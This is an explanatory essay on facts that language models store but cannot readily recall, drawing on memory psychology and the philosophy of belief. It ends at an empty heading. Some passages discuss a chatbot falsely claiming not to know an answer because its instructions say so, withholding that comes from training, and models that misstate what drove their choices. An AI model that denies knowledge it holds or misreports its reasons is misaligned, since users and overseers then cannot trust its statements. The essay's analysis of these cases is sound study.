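# Knowledge a language model holds but cannot readily report: what it means for elicitation and responsibility

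## What does it mean to say that a model holds information it cannot report?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and it retains many facts from that training, so it can answer questions about authors or football clubs without looking anything up. But a model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. It may answer a question incorrectly, then correctly once somebody rewords the question or adds context before it. Researchers say that the model has stored (or encoded) such a fact but has not recalled it. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out information or ability that a model has but does not show by default.

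A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and failed to retrieve it. Suppose a model tells a nurse that two drugs are safe together when they are not. The patient suffers the same harm either way, but the repair differs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that missing facts (empty shelves) call for a bigger model or more training text, while facts the model has but cannot reach (lost keys) call for work on how it uses what it already has.

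Their example is a small piece of pop history. The rock band Oasis played its first gig in August 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model can correctly state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and yet fail on the question which famous band played its first gig there. It is one fact, approached from two ends. (The wording needs some care. The club had been putting on bands since 1985, so "which band first played at the Boardwalk?" has another answer if one takes it literally, and a model that named an earlier band would not be making a mistake.)

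### How a model arrives at an answer

A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A large model has billions of them. They hold any fact the model has stored, but not in a form that anyone could read directly. The text that a user gives the model is the prompt. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any prompt it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be very likely. The program picks it, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again, and "Darwin" should then be the most likely token.

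Picking a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature, which Google's generative AI glossary defines as the degree of randomness in the output, controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

Suppose that, on the Boardwalk question, the model gives the first token "The" a probability of 0.40, "Happy" 0.20 and "Oasis", the correct answer, 0.15 (the numbers are invented). "The" leads to the Stone Roses and "Happy" to Happy Mondays. Both bands played the club, so these are sensible mistakes. If the program always takes the most likely token, it starts with "The", must continue from there, and names the Stone Roses every time. If it samples, it produces "Oasis" in roughly one try out of seven. The program never does a lookup that either finds the fact or fails, so a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether the model holds the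 fact.

While it processes a text, a model computes intermediate numbers called activations. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes the context and the activations but leaves the model's parameters, or weights, as they were. So if a model with no search engine or other tool fails on one prompt and succeeds on another, and the second prompt did not contain the answer or enough to work it out, the information must have been in the parameters during the failure too. Without that inference, there would be little reason to say that a model *holds* something it has just failed to produce.

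Many models also write intermediate text before they give a final answer. Calderon and colleagues call this thinking, whether a user's prompt asks for it or the developer trained the model to do it. Thinking can change an answer because, like a new prompt, it changes the text the model is continuing. A model that first lists the Manchester bands of the early 1990s will probably include "Oasis", and that name is then in the text when the model answers.

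### Four situations that look alike from outside

When someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model might wrongly answer "the Stone Roses" or say that it does not know. Either reply could have any of four explanations. The model may never have stored the fact. It may have stored the fact but not recalled it on this prompt. The fact may affect what the model does in other tasks even though the model cannot state it. Or the model may have been able to retrieve the answer but withheld it.

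Imagine a band that played only once, in a pub in 1994, and that nobody ever wrote about. Where it played is a clear case of a fact that a model never stored, because no training text mentions it. A model asked where the band first played may well name a pub, but the name would be a guess. Testers outside the company that built a model usually don't know what text it was trained on, so they have to infer that a fact is missing from the model's failure to produce it. Calderon and colleagues make the conditions for producing it as favourable as they can. They give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the words in question, and have it continue. A model that fails even then probably does not have the fact, but some other passage might have worked, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks can miss a fact the model has encoded.

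A recall failure is an error on a fact that the model has stored. Suppose a model answers "the Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question ten times out of ten. The tester then gives it the opening of an article about Oasis that mentions the Gallagher brothers and the year 1991, but no club, and ends with "played their first gig at". The model writes "the Boardwalk" ten times out of ten. The article did not name the club, so the model had already stored the link between the band and the club but failed to recall the band when given the club.

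The condition that the prompt must not supply the answer is easy to break by accident. A cue is anything added to a question that helps retrieval, such as the beginning of the answer. A model given "Oa" may well complete it as "Oasis", but so could a model that had read a list of British bands and nothing about the Boardwalk. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which studies cues of this kind, therefore calls an error that such a cue corrects "cue-recoverable" and treats whether the model had encoded the fact as a separate question. The paper also excludes single-token answers from its main results, since giving the first token would give the whole answer.

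Thinking raises a similar worry. A model might write that the club was small, in Manchester and open in the early 1990s, and that the most famous band to come out of the city in those years was Oasis, and then answer "Oasis". This reasonable guess would be right even if the model had stored no fact about the first gig. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test whether a model has encoded a fact, and allow thinking only when they test whether the model can answer questions about that fact.

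A stranger case is information that a model uses but cannot state. Suppose a travel company has a model write hundreds of walking tours of Manchester, each for fans of a particular band. The tours for Oasis fans nearly always go down Little Peter Street, where the Boardwalk club was, while the tours for Bee Gees fans hardly ever do. When the company asks why the street is on the route, the model cites Victorian brickwork. However the company words the question, and whether or not the model thinks before answering, it doesn't connect the band with the street or the club. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, allows for such cases by distinguishing what a system contains from what it uses and from what it can draw on when assessing itself.

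To establish a case like this, a tester needs two kinds of evidence. First, the behaviour has to depend on the information, so replacing Oasis with another band should change the route, and ideally so should interfering with the activations that seem to carry the link. Second, the model has to fail to state the information under every reasonable attempt to elicit it. "Cannot state" therefore means "has not stated under anything anyone has tried", and if somebody later finds a wording that brings out the Boardwalk, the case was only a recall failure. The model may also be using less information than it seems to. The tours would come out the same if it had learned only that the street and the band tend to appear in the same articles, and nothing about a first gig.

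A model withholds information when its training, an instruction or an incentive leads it not to state something it could retrieve in the same context. Suppose a pub quiz company offers its customers a chatbot, and the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types, forbids any help with this week's questions. A customer asks the Boardwalk question, which is one of them, and the chatbot replies that it has no idea. To test whether it is withholding the answer, we can delete the instruction, ask again in the same words, and see whether "Oasis" appears. If the model had failed to recall the band, deleting the instruction should make no difference.

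Withholding is harder to test for when it comes from training, because there is no instruction to delete. A tester can change what the model stands to gain by answering, retrain it a little, or read its thinking, which may contain the name even when the final answer does not. If the name is absent from the thinking too, that does not show whether the model knows it. A model can also withhold information without saying anything false. A chatbot that replied "I can't help with this week's quiz" would be withholding just as much as one that claimed not to know. Nor does an instruction to keep quiet prove that the model has the information. The quiz company's model might be unable to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis even without the instruction, in which case the instruction makes no difference and the model's claim not to know happens to be roughly accurate.

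Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. If the probe predicts Oasis while the model's output favours the Stone Roses, that is evidence against the fact simply being missing, unless the probe learned the answer from its own training, which is a real worry. The result would do much less to distinguish among the other three situations. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a short online explainer, lists several mechanisms that could each produce a strong reading inside the model and a weak one at the output. A later part of the network may push the right token down, or the information may never get routed to the output. The format may spread the probability over several ways of putting the same answer, or training to follow instructions and refuse requests may steer the output elsewhere. Researchers need to intervene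 in the model to tell these mechanisms apart. If they switch off the part suspected of suppressing "Oasis" and the probability of "Oasis" goes up, suppression was at least part of the cause.

### What depends on telling them apart

Oliver's Notes also points out that "the model knows X" is shorthand, and means little until one adds how somebody read X out. Whether a model knows stored information that it cannot report depends on the definition of "know". Calderon and colleagues reserve the word for facts that a model gets right across different wordings and in both directions. By that standard, the model in the Boardwalk case has encoded the fact but does not know it. That definition was made for measuring, and ordinary usage is more generous. Someone who cannot recall a colleague's name at a party still knows the name. Few readers will see a paradox in the Agatha Christie line that opens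 Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on language models, that we know "much more, or so I believe, than we know we know".

It is also hard to judge methods for drawing out such information. A method can turn wrong answers into right ones by supplying part of the answer, as the two-letter hint "Oa" may do, rather than by drawing out what the model has stored. Testers could easily check which had happened if they already knew what the model had stored, but they usually don't, and they built the method to find out.

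The last question is who is responsible for the consequences when a model does not report information it holds. The quiz company told its chatbot to keep quiet, so it has little ground for complaint when the chatbot does. Nobody told a model to miss the link between a club and a band, and if it misses a link between two drugs instead, it is not obvious that anyone lied or that a model can be blamed. The developer is a more plausible candidate for blame, but how plausible depends on which of the four situations it was and whether the developer could have found that out before the nurse did.

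## What does memory research say about information that is stored but hard to retrieve?

Psychologists had the same problem with people before language models existed, and they studied it mostly with lists of words. If someone hears 48 words and can repeat only 16, the other 32 may be gone, or they may still be in memory but need a cue to be recalled. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called information available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test, so accessibility depends on the question as well as on the memory.

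They played tapes of word lists to 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, sorted into categories, and the tape gave the name of each category before its words ("crimes", then "treason, theft"). The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Half of each class then wrote down what they could on a blank lined sheet (free recall), and the other half used a sheet that listed the category names (cued recall). Nobody had told the students there would be two kinds of sheet. Both halves had heard the same tape, so on average they had the same words in memory when the test began, and any difference between their results had to come from retrieval.

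On the 48-word list with one word per category, students given the category names recalled about 35 words and students given blank lines recalled about 16. The gap was smaller on shorter lists and on lists with more words per category, and it was not statistically significant for the list of twelve words in three categories. Everyone then took a second test with the category names. Students who had started with blank lines now recalled more on every list except the one with twelve words in three categories, although they never caught up with the others. Students who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second, so a second attempt alone did not improve recall.

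The category names seem to have helped students recall whole categories they would otherwise have missed. On lists with two or four words per category, students who remembered any word from a category remembered 2.32 of its words on average, whether their sheet gave the category names or only blank lines. A student with blank lines might forget the crimes entirely, but if she remembered "treason", she would probably remember "theft" as well.

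Recall also varies when the question stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled all three times.

### When the answer itself is a poor cue

A recognition test shows people the answer and asks whether they have met it before. Most people find this easier than recall. One might therefore expect the best cue for a word to be the word itself, and expect people to recognise any word they can recall.

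Tulving and Thomson showed in 1973 that people can fail to recognize a studied word that they can still recall when given the right cue. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their experiment. People studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER", knowing that they had to learn the word in capitals and that the other word might help them later. They then saw a new word strongly linked to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind, often including "water". When the experimenters asked them to circle any words they had studied, they circled only 24% of the targets they had just written down. When given "whisky" again, they recalled 63% of the targets.

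Tulving and Thomson's principle of encoding specificity says that a cue works only if it matches what the person stored at the time. Someone who learned "water" as something to put in whisky stored a drink, so they may not recognise it next to "lake", where it means something to swim in. But matching doesn't fully explain recognition. In the first of its own experiments, *Encoding specificity revisited* varied whether the study cue and the later cue had the same relation to the target word. People recognised 46% of the targets when both cues were similar in meaning to the target and 53% when both contrasted with it. Recognition fell to 32% when a contrasting study cue was followed by a similar one, as the principle predicts, but stayed at 46% when a similar study cue was followed by a contrasting one.

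The same thing happens with general knowledge, which people learn over years rather than in a laboratory. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, gave 54 students a list of 32 surnames, half of which belonged to people famous before 1950, and asked them to circle those. Later in the booklet, the students had to supply the famous surnames from a first name and a short description. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they then supplied correctly. Muter chose surnames that filled at least half a column of the Toronto telephone directory, so "Davis" alone could easily have made a student think of a neighbour. The effect would presumably be smaller with rarer names. Seeing the names on the first test may also have made them easier to supply on the second. Still, the first name and description helped students retrieve knowledge that they had not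 retrieved from the surname alone.

Even thorough learning does not remove the effect entirely. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had gone through the list perfectly twice, and they still failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had learned. A recognition test also relies on a particular cue, and a person can fail it but pass a recall test on the same word, so no single test measures everything a person has stored.

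### The tip of the tongue

In these experiments the psychologists knew what people had studied. Outside the laboratory nobody keeps such a list, and a person's feeling that a word is in there somewhere may be the first sign that it is. Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, the first systematic study of that feeling, read definitions of 49 uncommon words to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students in 1966. One was of a navigational instrument for measuring the altitude of the sun and stars at sea. Students who felt sure that they knew the word and were about to get it wrote down how many syllables they thought it had, its first letter, and any other words that came to mind. (In an earlier trial, people in this state had looked like someone "on the brink of a sneeze", or nearly so: the paper's phrase is "something like the brink of a sneeze".)

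The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, they either found the target word or recognised it when the experimenter read it out, so their guesses could be checked. They got the number of syllables right 57% of the time and the first letter right at least half the time (the paper gives 57% overall for the first letter, but its breakdown adds up to 50%). For comparison, the words they offered as similar in meaning shared the target's first letter 8% of the time and its number of syllables 20% of the time. So people who could not produce a word such as "sextant" often knew part of it.

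It is harder to say whether the students had the whole word in memory. Brown and McNeill considered that a student might have stored the definition with only a fragment of the word, something like "S, blank, T". Such a student would also accept "sextant" on hearing it, because it fits. Brown and McNeill suggested reading out invented words such as "sekrant" to see whether students accepted those too, but did not try it. The idea is doubtful as a general explanation, because in 95 of the 233 cases the student came up with the word before hearing it, and so had the whole word in memory.

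The usual explanation now is that finding a word takes two steps. A speaker first gets from the idea to the lemma, the word as a unit of grammar, and then from the lemma to the word's sounds. According to the transmission deficit account, the first step succeeds in a tip-of-the-tongue state but the second fails because too little activation reaches the sounds. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* explains that the links between the lemma and the sounds can weaken when someone uses a word rarely or has not used it for a long time. The account would explain why a person can define a word and give its first letter but not say it.

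If weak links cause tip-of-the-tongue states, hearing some of the word's sounds should help, and the review *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* reports that giving people the first sound or syllable often resolves the state. (Sok and colleagues do something similar with language models when they supply the first token of an answer.) The rival blocking hypothesis holds that similar-sounding words get in the way of the right one, so hearing them should make matters worse. Ouyang, Cai and Zhang (2020), in *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue*, showed young and older adults names before pictures of people they had to name. Names that sounded like the target made tip-of-the-tongue states less common, especially among the older adults. This favours the weak-link explanation, but *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue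 Phenomenon* describes conflicting findings and an ongoing dispute.

An experimenter who gives people the first sound of a word as a cue also needs to know how often they would recall the word without it. In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Brown (1991) found that people have tip-of-the-tongue states about once a week and resolve about half of them while the experience lasts. If people recall the word about half the time after a cue, the cue may therefore have had no effect.

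### How far people can tell what they know

A weaker version of the same experience is the feeling of knowing, the sense that one would recognise an answer that one can't recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate this feeling is in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), people first tried to recall an answer. If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then took a multiple-choice test. Hart found that the judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers people went on to recognise. Nelson and colleagues found that such judgments could also predict how well people relearned the answers.

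Koriat (1993) argues that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from the attempt to retrieve it, and that people can't inspect their memories to see whether the answer is there. Someone trying to think of a composer's name may recall a first letter, a nationality and the tune of a symphony. The more she recalls, the surer she feels that she knows the name, even if what she recalls is wrong. According to Koriat (1995), the feeling is usually accurate because such fragments are generally correct, but it will mislead her when they are not.

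A correct prediction can also be based on related knowledge rather than a memory of the answer. For example, a cricket fan who has forgotten who took the last wicket in a match may rightly expect to pick the bowler out of four names because she knows that the other three never bowl. The feeling of knowing is therefore decent evidence that a person remembers something relevant, but much poorer evidence of what they remember.

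### Memory that people use but cannot report

Some people with amnesia learn things that change what they do, even though they cannot report having learned them. In severe cases, people lose almost all ability to form memories, as the conductor Clive Wearing did after viral encephalitis in 1985 (Catalyst, a science magazine for schools, 2013). Suppose a patient with severe amnesia reads a list that includes the word "limerick". A few minutes later he does not remember the list, and when shown "limerick" he cannot say whether he has just read it. But if he is given a few of its letters with gaps between them and asked to write the first word that comes to mind, he is more likely to write "limerick" than if he had never seen the list. Psychologists call this effect priming, and people with amnesia often show it at or near normal strength.

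What people retrieve depends heavily on the instruction they are given. Challis, Chiu and colleagues (1993), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Cueing in Implicit and Explicit Retrieval*, gave people without amnesia the same cues under two kinds of instruction. A cue might be a fragment of the word "limerick" or a question asking for the name of a light-hearted five-line poem. The explicit instruction told people to think back to the list they had studied, while the implicit one just asked for a word. Because the cues were the same, any difference in the results comes from whether people were trying to remember. According to Koriat (1998), people know they have the information in explicit memory but may have information in implicit memory without knowing it.

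Reading "limerick" on the list left a trace that affects the patient's behaviour, and a psychologist who only asked him what he remembered would have missed it. His answer doesn't show whether he has stored the fact that the word was on the list but can't put it into words, or whether reading the word just made it easier to produce.

### Did the cue supply the answer?

Cued recall doesn't show that all forgetting is a failure of retrieval, but many people have believed that memories are never lost. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus surveyed people about this in 1980. According to PAR, a publisher of psychological tests, 84% of psychologists and 69% of other people agreed that memory is permanent and that hypnosis or some other special technique could eventually recover the details. This belief came partly from the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated patients'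 brains before surgery. Some patients reported vivid fragments of memory, and according to Catalyst, Penfield mistakenly concluded that the brain keeps a record of all experience.

The Loftuses objected that a detail reported after a cue need not have been stored all along. The person may have inferred it from the cue, general knowledge and remaining fragments of the memory, and may sincerely feel that she is remembering it. People can produce things they never stored. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study twelve words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with a word that was not on the list, in this case "sleep". On an immediate test, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time, and they also falsely recognised such words.

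Memories may also change after they are stored. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) discuss a witness who saw a hammer, later received misleading information, and remembered a screwdriver. On one view, the misleading information altered his memory of the hammer. A defender of permanent storage can reply that the original memory is still stored and nobody has found the right cue. No failure to retrieve the memory could refute that reply, which is a good reason not to give it much weight.

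The objection is much less damaging to Tulving and Pearlstone's modest claim that people had stored *some* of the words they could not recall. They checked for guessing themselves. For 24 words in six categories, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them, counting both right and wrong answers. Based on word-association norms, about 0.16 of a word would have been correct if those extra words had been guesses. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words. For 48 words in 48 categories, someone guessing every word would get fewer than four right according to the norms, but the category names increased recall by nearly twenty words.

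Guessing so rarely worked because "treason" is only one of many crimes that come to mind. The objection is more serious when the cues are stronger. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, used cues that, on average, would bring the target to mind 58% of the time in people who had never seen the list. Students studied 24 words, then produced a word on each of 48 trials, with or without a cue, and said whether they had studied it. Students given cues produced more of the studied words, but they called 22% of those words new, against 7% without cues. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many studied words they produced and recognised. In a second experiment, the researchers left out the question about recognition, and students given cues produced about as many studied words as before. Presumably they would not have recognised many of those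 words either, but an ordinary test would have counted them all as remembered.

Asking people whether they recognise their own answers does not perfectly separate memories from guesses. A student might produce a word because studying it had primed her and still call it new, as the amnesic patient would. She might also "recognise" a word she never studied, so Ozubko and colleagues included cues for words that nobody had studied. When students given cues produced these unstudied words, they wrongly called 13% of them old.

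Tulving and Thomson's experiment answers the objection in another way. If cues worked only by making guesses easier, "lake" should be a better cue for "water" than "whisky" is, because it brings "water" to mind far more readily. Yet people did much better with "whisky". *Encoding specificity revisited* reports a test of its first experiment's weak cues on people who had never seen the list. Even the most effective kind brought the target to mind first only 12% of the time.

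Recalling a word with a cue doesn't show that the memory is intact. A student who remembers only that one of the crimes began with "tr" will write "treason" once she sees the word "crimes", using both the partial memory and the cue. Tulving and Pearlstone claimed only that people had stored enough to reproduce the word when they had the cue. This is a much weaker claim than that memory is a permanent record, but an experiment can establish it.

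### Testing for a stored memory

Suppose a man at a party cannot remember a colleague's name, and a psychologist wants to know whether it is in his memory. She should try different cues before deciding that it is not, such as a photograph, the name of a project the two worked on, or a description of the room where they met. Since "whisky" worked better than "lake", she should not try only the cues that seem most closely related to the answer. She should also repeat the original question, because he might simply remember the name the second time.

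She then has to measure how often people would get the name right by guessing. If she tells him that the colleague's name begins with J and he says "John", he may have remembered it, but John is so common that a stranger might have guessed it too. She can check by giving strangers the same cue. If the name had been Jethro, a correct answer would be much stronger evidence that he remembered it.

Recognition should be scored separately. If a tester asks someone to pick the right name from John, Peter and Michael, he has a one in three chance of guessing it, and a better chance if he remembers only that the name was short. Adding Jack and Jim to the choices would make the test harder to pass with only a partial memory. But if he fails, the tester still can't conclude that the name is gone from his memory, because Muter's students could complete famous names that they had just failed to recognise.

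## When does a stored but unretrieved fact count as something believed or known?

Suppose the psychologist proves that the man at the party had his colleague's name, Jethro, in memory. Whether he knew the name while he was unable to say it depends on what it takes to know something, so more cues won't settle the question.

On the traditional analysis, someone knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has a justification for it. (Most philosophers now think these three conditions are not quite enough, but that doesn't matter here.) *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) applies this analysis to language models. Our example model gets from Oasis to the Boardwalk but names the Stone Roses when asked about the club. The fact is true both times, and the justification, if a model can have one, presumably comes from the same accurate articles. The model keeps no record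 of those articles, but people often forget their evidence too. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Ichabod, who learned something on excellent evidence ten years ago, has forgotten all the evidence, and still unhesitatingly affirms what he learned. Most people would call him justified. So if the model knows the fact on one prompt and not on the other, the difference is probably whether it believes the fact.

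### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while she is thinking about it, and dispositional (or standing) the rest of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains dispositions with the example of a runner, Corina. It can be true that she runs a six-minute mile even while she is asleep, if she would do it under some conditions. In the same way, a man can believe that his colleague's name is Jethro while he is thinking about lunch.

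The problem at the party is that he is thinking about the name and wants it, but still can't recall it. It is as though Corina had tried to run a six-minute mile and taken nine minutes. We wouldn't conclude from one bad race that she can't do it, but we would want to know how often this happens.

A disposition to form a belief is not yet a belief. Someone asked whether Liam Gallagher is shorter than the Eiffel Tower will readily say yes, though she has probably never considered the matter. Robert Audi argued in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that people do not already believe everything they would accept if asked. A dispositional belief is already stored and only needs retrieving, whereas she formed this one when she heard the question. Frise repeats a more extreme case from Goldman, in which a train passenger has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. He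 is about to form many beliefs about the landscape but does not have them yet.

The same goes for a language model. If it works out "Oasis" from general knowledge, it was only disposed to form the answer, whereas a stored link was already there. Audi's distinction therefore helps separate recall from guesswork, but it doesn't settle whether a link the model has stored but fails to retrieve is a belief.

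### Is it enough to have the fact stored?

According to representationalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the majority view, believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays the right role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it during a video about molluscs. On this view, Kai believed it all along because the representation stayed in memory. But the representation also has to be "apt to be deployed" as beliefs are, for example in drawing conclusions or working out how to get something.

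A representationalist can say that the Boardwalk model believes the fact and sometimes fails to retrieve it, just as the man does with Jethro's name. But it is unclear whether the link is "apt" to be deployed, because the model uses it whenever a question names Oasis but not when a question names only the club. Representationalism alone doesn't specify how many such failures are compatible with belief.

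Frise thinks that representationalism has a much worse problem, because if it is true, people have no stored beliefs at all. Memory reduces information when taking it in, alters it again when storing it, and adds to it at retrieval, so what is stored is mostly fragments from which a person rebuilds the belief. Memory also doesn't mark the fragments as true. Someone who merely imagined beer in the fridge may store much the same thing as someone who saw it there, and she takes it as real or imagined only when she retrieves it. Frise allows that well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, but thinks it would be odd if those were our only stored beliefs. He suggests that we believe the rest in a derivative sense. The man "D-believes" that his colleague is Jethro if he is disposed to believe it, disposed to think that he believed it before, and not disposed to think that he had since changed his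 mind.

Only half of this argument applies to a language model. Its parameters do not change between prompts, so the stored fact stays intact. But models also learn from novels, jokes and conspiracy theories, and a model can recite the case that the Moon landings were faked about as fluently as the case that they happened. The model has stored both claims, so if it believes only one of them, belief must require more than storage.

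Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed some further conditions in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. To avoid implying that Otto also believes everything in New York's libraries, they point out that he consults the notebook constantly, gets the information without difficulty, automatically endorses what he finds, and wrote the information there because he had endorsed it in the past.

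In a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, an online discussion of the case, Daniel Weiskopf suggests that an accessible trace of some information may be enough for remembering it but not for believing it. That seems right for the model and the Moon landings. The Boardwalk problem is different, since the model plainly asserts the fact whenever it retrieves it but can't readily retrieve it when the question starts from the other end.

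### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and react as though it were true. A single disposition is not enough. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person says so without hesitation and agrees when others say it. We would also expect her to skate somewhere else.

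Sometimes a person has only part of the pattern. In Eric Schwitzgebel's example, Juliet has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent, yet her unguarded reactions and her judgments of particular people are systematically racist. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) calls this an "in-between" state, in which it is not quite right to say either that she has the belief or that she lacks it.

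The Boardwalk model looks like an in-between case too. It names the right club when asked about Oasis, and it might well agree if a user said that Oasis started there. But it names the wrong band when asked about the club, and it might leave Oasis out if asked to plan an exhibition on the Boardwalk's history. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel says belief also involves dispositions to have experiences, such as a disposition to feel surprised when the beer is not in the fridge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that a system without experiences could therefore be at most a borderline believer. A model that feels nothing would then be in between even on whether Paris is in France, and we could no longer use the label to distinguish the Boardwalk case. It is more useful here to count only what a model does and infers.

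Dispositions can also distinguish failing to recall a fact from withholding it. One standard objection to dispositionalism concerns a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but prudently keeps quiet, and so behaves much as a supporter would. The usual reply is that he would speak if it were safe, and that he privately disapproves in the meantime. The quiz company's chatbot is in a similar position if it would name Oasis as soon as the company deleted the instruction. It has the ordinary dispositions that go with belief, plus a reason not to express it, whereas the model that names the Stone Roses lacks some of those dispositions.

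In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four model families choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the feature that a language model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". The statistical model only estimates what drove the choices, so some mismatches may be its errors rather than the language models'.

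Not everyone accepts that such cases favour dispositionalism. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the theory do not succeed. A representationalist can describe the Boardwalk case without those improvements, as a stored belief that the model can retrieve under some conditions and not others. That description also has an advantage, since "in between" doesn't tell us which half of the pattern is missing. A model that could recall the band from the club but not the club from the band would be equally in between, but would make the opposite mistakes.

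Daniel Dennett's interpretationism also starts from behaviour, but the test is whether an observer can predict that behaviour by crediting the system with beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of motion to predict a diver's path to the water. We take the design stance when we use our knowledge of how hearts work to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. We take the intentional stance when we explain that Heddy is boarding up her windows because she thinks a hurricane may be coming. According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

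If we credit the model with the belief that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, we will correctly predict its answers about Oasis but not its answer about the club. An observer who wants to predict the mistake does better with the design stance. If most of the training articles named Oasis first and the club afterwards, she might expect the model to be better at recalling the club from the band than the band from the club. Dennett does not require perfect prediction, so he could still credit the model with the belief. He also accepts that two interpretations of a system may be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which beliefs it really has.

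### Having a fact for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man in almost exactly the model's position. Jack rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If you ask him who lives in 23-H, he struggles to answer, though he says he knows and asks you not to tell him. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

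If we say Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify what information he has *relative to a task*. They do this with an access table, which lists situations and the information available in each. The table for the Boardwalk model would include the fact in the row "given the band, asked for the club" but not in the row "given the club, asked for the band".

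Ordinary information can be easy to look up in one direction and hard to look up in the other. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized phone books sorted by number, because they could look up who had a given number and then gain that person's confidence by using the name. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings, but because it is sorted by name, finding a given number would mean reading hundreds of pages.

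Elga and Rayo argue that even if Jack believes nothing about 23-H until somebody mentions Beatrice, something about him beforehand must explain why he then forms the belief so quickly and easily. If the explanation is a memory that he can recall on one question but not on the other, we still need the table to describe what he can recall.

Elga and Rayo also reject the idea that someone believes a thing as soon as it appears in any row of the table. In one of their examples, a cyclist usually starts a right turn by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but most of them will tell you the opposite, so it would be strange to say without qualification that they believe they steer left. The point matters even more for language models, because one suitable prompt is enough to show that a model has stored a fact. If one row were enough for belief, the model would believe everything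 it has stored. As a rule of thumb, Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. There are hundreds of ordinary ways to show that you believe Paris is in France, so failing at one hardly matters. A belief about Oasis's first gig can be shown in far fewer ways, and the model fails at one of the main ones.

A plain yes or no in each row is often too crude. A model that names Oasis on one try in seven has some access to the fact, but not ready access. The formal version of the theory in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) represents one mind by a family of credence functions, each of which assigns degrees of confidence for a particular choice. It can therefore describe a model that is confident about the club when given the band but leans only slightly towards the band when given the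 club. A model's token probabilities are not themselves such credences, because they also reflect wording.

### Four conditions for a language model

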